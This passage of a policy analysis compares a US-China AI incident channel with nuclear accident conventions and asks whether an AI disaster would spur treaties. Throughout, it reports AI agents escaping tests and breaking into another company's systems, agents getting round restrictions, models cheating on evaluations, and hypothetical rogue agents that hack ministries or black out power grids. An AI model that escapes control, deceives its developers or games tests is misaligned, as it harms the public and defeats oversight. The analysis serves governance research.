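The convention is weak, as its record shows, but it is much stronger than the channel. A government that hid a serious release would be breaking a promise that the other parties could quote. Under the September lists, each government promises only to set up the channel. If one then says nothing about an accident, its rival can complain about bad faith but cannot point to a duty to report.

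The channel also leaves out other countries. If an American AI agent hacked a hospital in Brazil, Washington would have nothing to report to Beijing, and Brazil is not a party to the channel. AI has no body like the IAEA to pass on warnings, so if the two largest AI powers warn only each other, other countries will depend on one of them to share the news.

The AI talks could become more useful than the 1986 conventions in one respect. A duty to report starts only after something has gone wrong, whereas exchanging methods for testing models before release might prevent some accidents. This would resemble the reviews that nuclear operators began doing of one another's plants through WANO. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to stay at about that level in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington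 think tank. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practice on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, without negotiated commitments or discussion of export controls.

### Would the government know what to report?

The convention puts the duty to warn on states, not on the companies that run reactors. This works because states already had ways of finding out about accidents. The Soviet Union owned its nuclear stations, and American plants had to report significant events to the NRC.

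American officials have no comparable source of information about AI. Before they could warn Beijing, an AI company would have to notice what its agents had done, understand that it was serious and tell someone in Washington. In July OpenAI needed days to find out that its agents were responsible, and no federal law required it to report the incident. A useful warning would have to explain what the agents had done, how they had got out and which other systems they might have reached.

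Some state and foreign laws cover part of this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The definition includes:

- a theft of the model, or a loss of control over it, that kills or injures someone;
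- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by mass casualties or very large financial damage;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The office may pass reports on to the federal government but doesn't have to. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours to report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, for reports to the EU's AI Office.

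Beijing can probably learn of an AI incident faster than Washington can. Since November 2025, Chinese cybersecurity rules have required companies to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours, although the drafters had hacks and outages in mind, not AI agents that escape from a test. China's government also has more ways to force companies to disclose information. China might therefore have more to report if both governments used the channel in good faith. But nobody outside China could check whether it was sharing what it knew, and its record on reporting disease outbreaks is poor.

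The reporting duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, or the resident evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act, would give American officials more to report. Either would improve the channel more than further talks with Beijing about its design, because officials can only report incidents they know about.

### An agent enters a foreign government's system

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. One agent escapes its test environment, enters a server at a Chinese provincial ministry and copies some files, looking for anything that might help it pass the test. Nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. The company notices two days later. The table applies several existing or proposed rules to this case. The criteria from the 1971 and 1986 nuclear agreements appear as they would read if governments rewrote them for AI.

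| Rule | Would it require a warning? | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel, as announced | No, but Washington could choose to send one | Chinese government | No fixed time |
| Test of the 1986 convention | Yes, if the intrusion could matter for China's security | China and an international body | Forthwith |
| Test of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement | Only if China might take it for an attack and there was a risk of war | Chinese government | Immediately |
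| California's law | Probably not, unless the agent had deceived its developer | State emergency office | Within 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cyberattack | EU AI Office | Within 5 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | No, because it excludes structured tests | Department of Homeland Security | Within 15 days |

Only the two nuclear notification tests would require the United States to tell the country whose system the AI agent had entered. Under the domestic rules, the information goes to a regulator at home or in Brussels, and none of those rules requires the regulator to tell China.

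Small changes to the facts would change the answers. If the agent had entered a hospital's network and a patient had died, California's law might apply. If it had entered the network of China's missile forces, the 1971 test would require an immediate call, though it requires none for an intrusion into the provincial ministry's network. If the company had never noticed the intrusion, none of the rules in the table would have worked.

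A rule based on harm would work poorly here, because nobody can tell in the first hours, when a warning is most useful, whether copied files will matter. It would be simpler to require a warning whenever an AI agent enters a system without authorisation, whatever it does once inside. That rule would produce many calls, as would a duty to report laboratory accidents. Limiting the duty to systems that belong to the other government or keep essential services running would keep the number down and cover the cases that a rival is most likely to misread.

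Unlike a radioactive cloud, an AI agent that escapes a company's control could be mistaken for a deliberate act. To Chinese technicians, an intrusion from American servers would look like espionage. CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily take a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. A call from Washington explaining that a company had lost control of an agent would therefore be useful even if it did nothing to limit the damage.

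However, Beijing might not believe the call. The two governments spy on each other's networks, and in October 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps its official time. "It was our AI" would be a convenient excuse for a spy agency caught hacking. To convince Beijing, the United States would have to hand over logs or let Chinese engineers speak to the company, which would reveal how capable the model was and perhaps how to defeat its safeguards. A government reporting a reactor accident had fewer secrets to lose, and anyone downwind could check its report by measuring radiation.

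Regular contact might help, because officials are more likely to believe people they already know. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum with a narrow scope and regular meetings, set up before a crisis. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when both see some practical value in them. The agreement's history is less encouraging. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in April 2024.

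### Did the incidents cause the channel?

The dialogue came before the July break-in. Trump and Xi agreed on it at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and China's government confirmed it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that the shared worry at the time was misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. A new communications channel had also been a possible subject for the summit.

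Planning for the next round of talks also began without any push from OpenAI's public admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) appeared on 21 July, the day of that admission, and repeated a Reuters report based on several sources, so officials must already have been making arrangements.

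The incidents could still have influenced what came out of the talks. In May the two governments had confirmed only that they would talk, and by September they had added a channel for incidents. InfoCom reports that Bessent concentrated on the channel in his meetings with Chinese officials before the summit. The timing fits, and a line for reporting accidents is a natural request after a summer of accidents. But Chinese and American specialists had been proposing one anyway, and hotlines between rival governments are an old idea. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi agreed on one for cybercrime cases in 2015.

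Trump's statements are evidence against a large effect. Before the summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Earlier that month he had called the whole danger a hoax. Neither government's list mentions the July attack, a loss of control or any fault at home. Bessent, who negotiated the channel, still described the danger as coming from China. After the Shenzhen meeting he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

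Chinese commentators distanced themselves in the same way. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and analysts attributed the September talks to Washington's fear that it was losing the AI race, after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the economist Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Each side could take the other's interest in talking as a sign of weakness or calculation, without changing its opinion of itself.

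The Soviet Union also made its 1986 offer before its leaders blamed the country's own reactors, but by then other governments had a grievance and were demanding a treaty. In 2026 no foreign government had a comparable complaint. Hugging Face is American, and although Chinese companies publish models on its site, the July agents are not known to have harmed them.

### Summits and trade

The two governments had already talked about AI. Biden and Xi agreed to do so at their summit in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, called the exchange in-depth and professional. The meeting produced no joint statement, as China-US Focus (2024) had expected of a first meeting, and no second round followed before Biden left office. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the lack of progress on who was in the delegations, and want senior officials to bring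 real technical experts.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side in Geneva, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a matter of security and risk. China seemed to value them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used talks on climate change. On that view, China gets most of the benefit just from holding the dialogue and has little reason to press for precise obligations.

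Under Trump the American side has moved closer to that approach. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent, who also runs much of the trade negotiation, would lead the delegation. The September list that includes the AI channel also has tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year, and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. By then Trump and Xi had met twice in 2026 and expected to meet twice more. Leaders who meet that often need something to announce, and a phone line is one of the easiest things to agree on, since neither country has to buy anything, close anything or let anyone in.

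The connection with trade could help the channel, because both governments want the wider truce to last, but it could also expose the channel to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and two Chinese ministries objected. The meeting still went ahead, but a larger dispute might end the AI talks. China also has a habit of declining contact in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

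US-Soviet relations were also bad in September 1986. Soviet police had arrested the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff on a spying charge at the end of August, and he was still unable to leave Moscow when delegates in Vienna adopted the conventions. The two governments signed anyway. Once the early notification convention was in force for both, neither could suspend its duty to report an accident because of an unrelated dispute.

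## Could a larger AI accident at home do what Chernobyl did?

The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody and gave no foreign government a serious grievance, so they are weak evidence of what a real disaster would do. Some writers on AI expect a disaster to persuade governments when arguments have not. Others think it would come too late, or that governments would learn the wrong lesson from it.

### Reasons to expect a similar effect

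An AI agent can do harm abroad more easily than a reactor can, because software arrives intact wherever there is a connection, while fallout thins out as it travels. In May 2017 WannaCry, an ordinary malicious program without any AI, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. Harm abroad mattered most in the earlier accidents, so the ease with which AI could cause it is the best reason to think that an AI disaster could lead to a treaty.

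Software can also leave better evidence than a reactor. Engineers waited three years to get a camera into the damaged core at Three Mile Island, while the investigators of the July break-in published their analysis of the agents' messages and reasoning within six weeks. But OpenAI owned the records and decided what the investigators could examine, and a foreign government would have even less access.

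Nobody could hide a large accident, such as a long blackout, as Soviet officials hid the explosion at Mayak, but smaller ones may be easier to hide. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, that incidents inside a company's own systems can stay hidden. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". A government would therefore learn of a disaster but perhaps not of the near misses before it, and its ministers could say that nobody had warned them.

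History also gives some reason for hope. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly think that foresight alone rarely produces durable systems of rules.

Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks failed in many countries at once. Governments made the G20, a group of large economies, their main forum for economic policy, and replaced a weaker body with the Financial Stability Board. They also agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold, which both the United States and China follow. Basel III goes further than the 1986 conventions because it restricts what companies do before anything goes wrong. But it is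 not a treaty, so each country has to write it into its own law. The United States and China were also on much better terms in 2008 than they are now.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed of that response to four things: the harm hit all the major economies, experts understood how it spread, suitable institutions existed, and a few officials had the power to act quickly. Their claim that WannaCry clarified what states must not do to one another's hospitals is less convincing, because the United Nations had drawn up norms of this kind in 2015, two years before the attack. They say WannaCry changed British crisis planning but produced very little international governance, because no institution was responsible for the problem.

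### Reasons for doubt

Foreign scientists could trace Chernobyl's fallout to its source. With AI, people might agree on which program did the damage and still disagree about whose fault it was. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it may be unclear whether to blame the system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer. A database cited in the paper counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people.

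Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the hypothetical example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could reply that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. This reply would be harder to argue with because it would be partly true.

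Someone could also cause an incident deliberately and make it look like an accident. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises this as a problem for any treaty whose limits relax after a period without incidents, since a person who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. This possibility also lets any government claim that a genuine accident was deliberate, as a Russian general did about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. A company can settle much of the argument by confessing, as OpenAI did in July, but it has less reason to confess when the damages could bankrupt it.

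Even a company that accepts the blame can describe the accident as a flaw in one model and announce a fix. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this unfavourably with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to its probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and when a model misbehaves, they usually retrain it until it misbehaves less often.

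OpenAI did somewhat better than that in July, because it linked the break-in to how it rewarded its agents in training. But another agent got around its restrictions two months later.

The evidence that many models share the problem is fairly strong. CNAS cites METR's finding that at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. A minister who blamed a disaster on one bad model would have to ignore these results, though ministers could ignore test results more easily than a wrecked reactor.

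### Getting used to it

Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people will get used to AI misbehaving. An AI's first clumsy attempt to escape would get attention, but a slightly better one would seem familiar, and by the time an attempt succeeded it would be too late to react.

*Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell, Dubey and colleagues, describes experiments that suggest why gradual trends cause so little alarm. The researchers told 799 people about an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating, and showed each of them one graph covering 1939 to 2019. Half the graphs showed the average winter temperature, and the others showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both kinds.

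People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change higher. The difference was modest but reliable, at 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54) in the published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). In a second experiment, the researchers asked 398 people whether there had been a sudden change.

| | Saw temperatures | Saw whether the lake froze |
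|---|---|---|
| Average rating of climate change's impact, from 1 to 10 (first experiment) | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Thought there had been a sudden change (second experiment) | 56% | 73% |

Neither kind of graph contained a sudden change, because the researchers generated both with a steady trend. The difference in ratings remained when they added a trend line to the temperature graphs and when they showed 247 people real records of lakes and temperatures.

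These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI, because they tested how people read a graph in one sitting and didn't follow anyone getting used to a danger over several years. They do suggest that a series of incidents, each slightly worse than the last, will worry people less than an event that either happens or doesn't. A large accident would be such an event, but if it came after dozens of smaller ones, officials might still treat it as part of a trend they had stopped paying attention to.

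### The cost of stopping

Gorbachev refused to close the oldest RBMKs because the country needed their electricity. A government might likewise refuse to shut down an AI system that had just caused a disaster, if the country's hospitals and banks could not work without it. Wilkinson and colleagues already list dependence on a few AI providers among the risks that could cause a crisis.

But governments could forbid new, more powerful models and leave existing ones running. The sort of agreement discussed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* would restrict development while probably letting people use systems at least as powerful as today's. This would spare the hospitals and banks, and most of the cost would fall on AI companies and their investors, who have spent heavily because they expect better models. They are a smaller group than the users of AI but much better organised.

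### A disaster that looks like a weapon

A frightening display of what a technology can do may also make governments want more of it. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were deliberate, but they are the clearest case of a new technology alarming every major government at once. Hatz reports that from 1944 to 1951 leaders seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. One was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and his scientists tested one in 1949.

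An AI that blacked out half a continent would horrify ministers, but some generals would see it as a potential weapon. Governments' objections to a weapon can also depend on who is using it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathised with its fight against Russia. In Tan's model, a disaster that raises the stakes without lowering a state's confidence makes that state race harder.

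An accident differs from an attack because it shows power that nobody was controlling. A weapon that might disable its owner's own power stations is less attractive than an atomic bomb was in 1945. A government might miss this if it thought its own engineers could do better.

### Would there be a second chance?

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection. They think "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to switch it off. In their view, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that humanity survives will come from a much weaker system, and people will probably draw conclusions about weak systems.

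Their objection depends on how wide the gap is between an AI that can do serious damage and one that nobody can stop. The agents in July could break out of a test and into another company, but could not prevent OpenAI from shutting them down, so there is at least some gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes an imagined future that depends on it. The world deletes every copy of a dangerous AI and recognises it as a warning. The United States and China each still fear that the other will race ahead, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs and to check that both comply.

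If AI improves quickly, the gap may not last long enough for this. Governments took five months to adopt the 1986 conventions even though experts had already written most of the text, and a verified limit on AI training would be far harder to negotiate.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a small AI disaster might lead to a good response. Politicians might use it to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban. The United States responded similarly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised. It overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to.

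Their example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Nobody could rule out a laboratory accident as the cause, yet in August 2025 they found that research into making viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unhindered around the world. They acknowledge that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

### A week without electricity

Forecasters have published many dates for the arrival of advanced AI, but apparently no survey of how governments would respond to a disaster. The closest evidence is the private remark about a Chernobyl-scale disaster that Stuart Russell passed on to NDTV. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, an article in the American magazine Noema, he said that a company head, probably the same one, did not expect governments to step in without such a disaster. According to Russell, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have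 both said that they want to stop but will do so only if everyone else does. The speaker has an interest in the answer, because company heads in that position would naturally like governments to step in.

Without forecasts, a hypothetical case can show where the response might break down. Norman asked whether a rogue AI that shut down power grids in several countries for a week would bring governments together. The answer depends largely on whose AI it was and which countries lost power.

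#### An American system that harms mainly Americans

Suppose an unreleased AI agent escapes while an American company is testing it, and disables the software that controls the power network. Most of the United States and parts of Canada, whose grids are connected, lose electricity for a week. Several hundred people die.

Everyone would know about the blackout within minutes, but not its cause. In 2024 American security agencies said that Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of American infrastructure companies, so people would suspect China first. OpenAI needed about a week to discover what its agents had done in July. A week of suspicion between two nuclear powers might be more dangerous than the blackout. The AI incident channel would be useful, although Washington would be using it to ask Beijing a question rather than to warn it.

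Once the company had confessed, the president could treat the disaster as one firm's crime. That would be harder than it was in July, because the victims would be voters and the grid's owners and regulators would have failed too. There is a precedent for a broader inquiry. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and the Canadian province of Ontario. Officials in each country at first blamed the other. A joint task force then traced the failure to an Ohio company and to reliability rules that were only voluntary. Congress made such rules compulsory in 2005.

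Such an accident would probably lead to costly changes at home. Congress already has draft bills that would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and few members would want to vote against them after a week without power.

Canada would have a strong claim to a promise of warning before any future accident could reach it, and as a close ally it would probably get that promise. China would have no such claim, and its officials could blame the disaster on reckless American companies, as Soviet officials did after Three Mile Island. After that accident, however, the United States could refit its reactors without worrying that the Soviet Union would get ahead. If it halted its most advanced AI, it would fear losing its lead to China, so it would have a selfish reason to ask China to stop as well. Lost confidence could then lead to talks with a rival even though no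 harm had reached the rival's territory. But Beijing might prefer to use the pause to catch up.

#### A Chinese system that harms its neighbours

Now suppose the agent belongs to a Chinese company and blacks out South Korea, Japan and Vietnam, but not China.

The Chinese government would probably learn the cause before anyone else, since its companies have to report serious incidents within hours, but it might not disclose it. China's neighbours would have no fallout to measure, and the best evidence would be on computers in China. If the company that made the model had published it for anyone to download, the government could suggest that an unknown foreigner had been running it, and outsiders could not easily disprove this. The dispute could remain unresolved, like the one over the origin of COVID-19.

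Chinese leaders might still blame their own system in private, as the Soviet Politburo did in July 1986, while publicly punishing a few managers. The government could go further, as it did after the Beijing SARS leak of 2004. It could shut down a company's research overnight, without waiting for a legislature. But it would be reluctant to slow the whole industry, because it wants AI agents in use throughout the economy by 2030.

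The pressure from abroad would be much greater than in the American case. Three governments, two of them American allies, would demand warnings and compensation. Beijing might try to look responsible, as Moscow did in 1986, by proposing a treaty on accident notification, perhaps under the world AI cooperation organisation it proposed in 2025. Such a treaty would be a small concession. But Beijing could hardly propose one while denying that the accident was Chinese, whereas Moscow had admitted that its reactor had exploded.

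#### How the two cases differ

The American accident is more likely to change a government's opinion of its own competence, while the Chinese one is more likely to produce a treaty. Either accident could make the other power more confident. American officials who already say that China has no guardrails would see a Chinese accident as proof, and they might conclude that it was even more urgent for the United States to win.

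Wilkinson and colleagues think lasting rules are most likely to follow a crisis that hurts all the major powers about equally. If an AI agent caused blackouts in China and the United States in the same week, neither country could easily feel superior, at least until investigators learned who was responsible for the agent.

### Preparing for the day after

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have treaties drafted before a crisis. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down a group of gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. In their view, a useful draft needs three things:

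- Governments have already settled its main obligations and wording.
- It comes in parts, so that they can adapt it to the kind of crisis that occurs.
- Existing bodies can enforce it.

The IAEA's guidelines on reporting accidents did much of this drafting before Chernobyl. But how ambitious a draft can be depends on whether countries can check compliance. Governments could write an AI notification treaty now, but a limit on training runs would need technology such as chips that report how people are using them, which according to Wilkinson and colleagues does not exist on a large scale. If engineers haven't built it by the time of a disaster, governments will probably have only the weaker notification treaty ready.

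Another proposal is to agree in advance which events will set off a response. Since the financial crisis, regulators have scored the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically has to hold more capital. Wilkinson and colleagues would give governments emergency powers over AI that work similarly, letting them demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, with courts and strict transparency rules to prevent abuse. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) draws on other industries for ways to add up small incidents and act before anyone is hurt, and on civil aviation for ways to report near misses.

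Fixed triggers might also reduce habituation, because officials would have to say whether an incident had met one, much as people in the climate experiment could see whether the lake had frozen. But a company would have a reason to describe an incident as falling just short of the trigger.

The early explanation of a disaster also matters because it is hard to correct. INSAG took six years to withdraw several of its charges against Chernobyl's operators. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations by several countries, crisis exercises for officials, and a formal emergency role for the government institutes that test AI. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart has about $88 million, according to CNAS. On that budget, the American institute would struggle to tell the president within a day whether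 an AI had caused a blackout.

But an explanation prepared in advance can be wrong. In 2001, the officials who wanted to overthrow Iraq's government also had an explanation ready. People who have been waiting for an AI disaster to prove their point will be tempted to treat any disaster as proof, and their opponents will accuse them of doing so even when they are right.

Few people who make these proposals want to depend on a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "second-best" to governments agreeing beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose waiting for a clearer alarm, because hoping for one becomes an excuse to do nothing about the warnings that already exist.

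People who want AI to develop quickly have their own reasons to fear a disaster. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI and leave the United States behind its competitors. It notes that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984.

Rules written in a hurry also tend to favor whoever writes them. Poorer countries hurt by the 2008 financial crisis had little influence over the banking rules that followed. If the United States and China wrote the rules after an AI disaster, the countries that had lost their electricity might have just as little influence.
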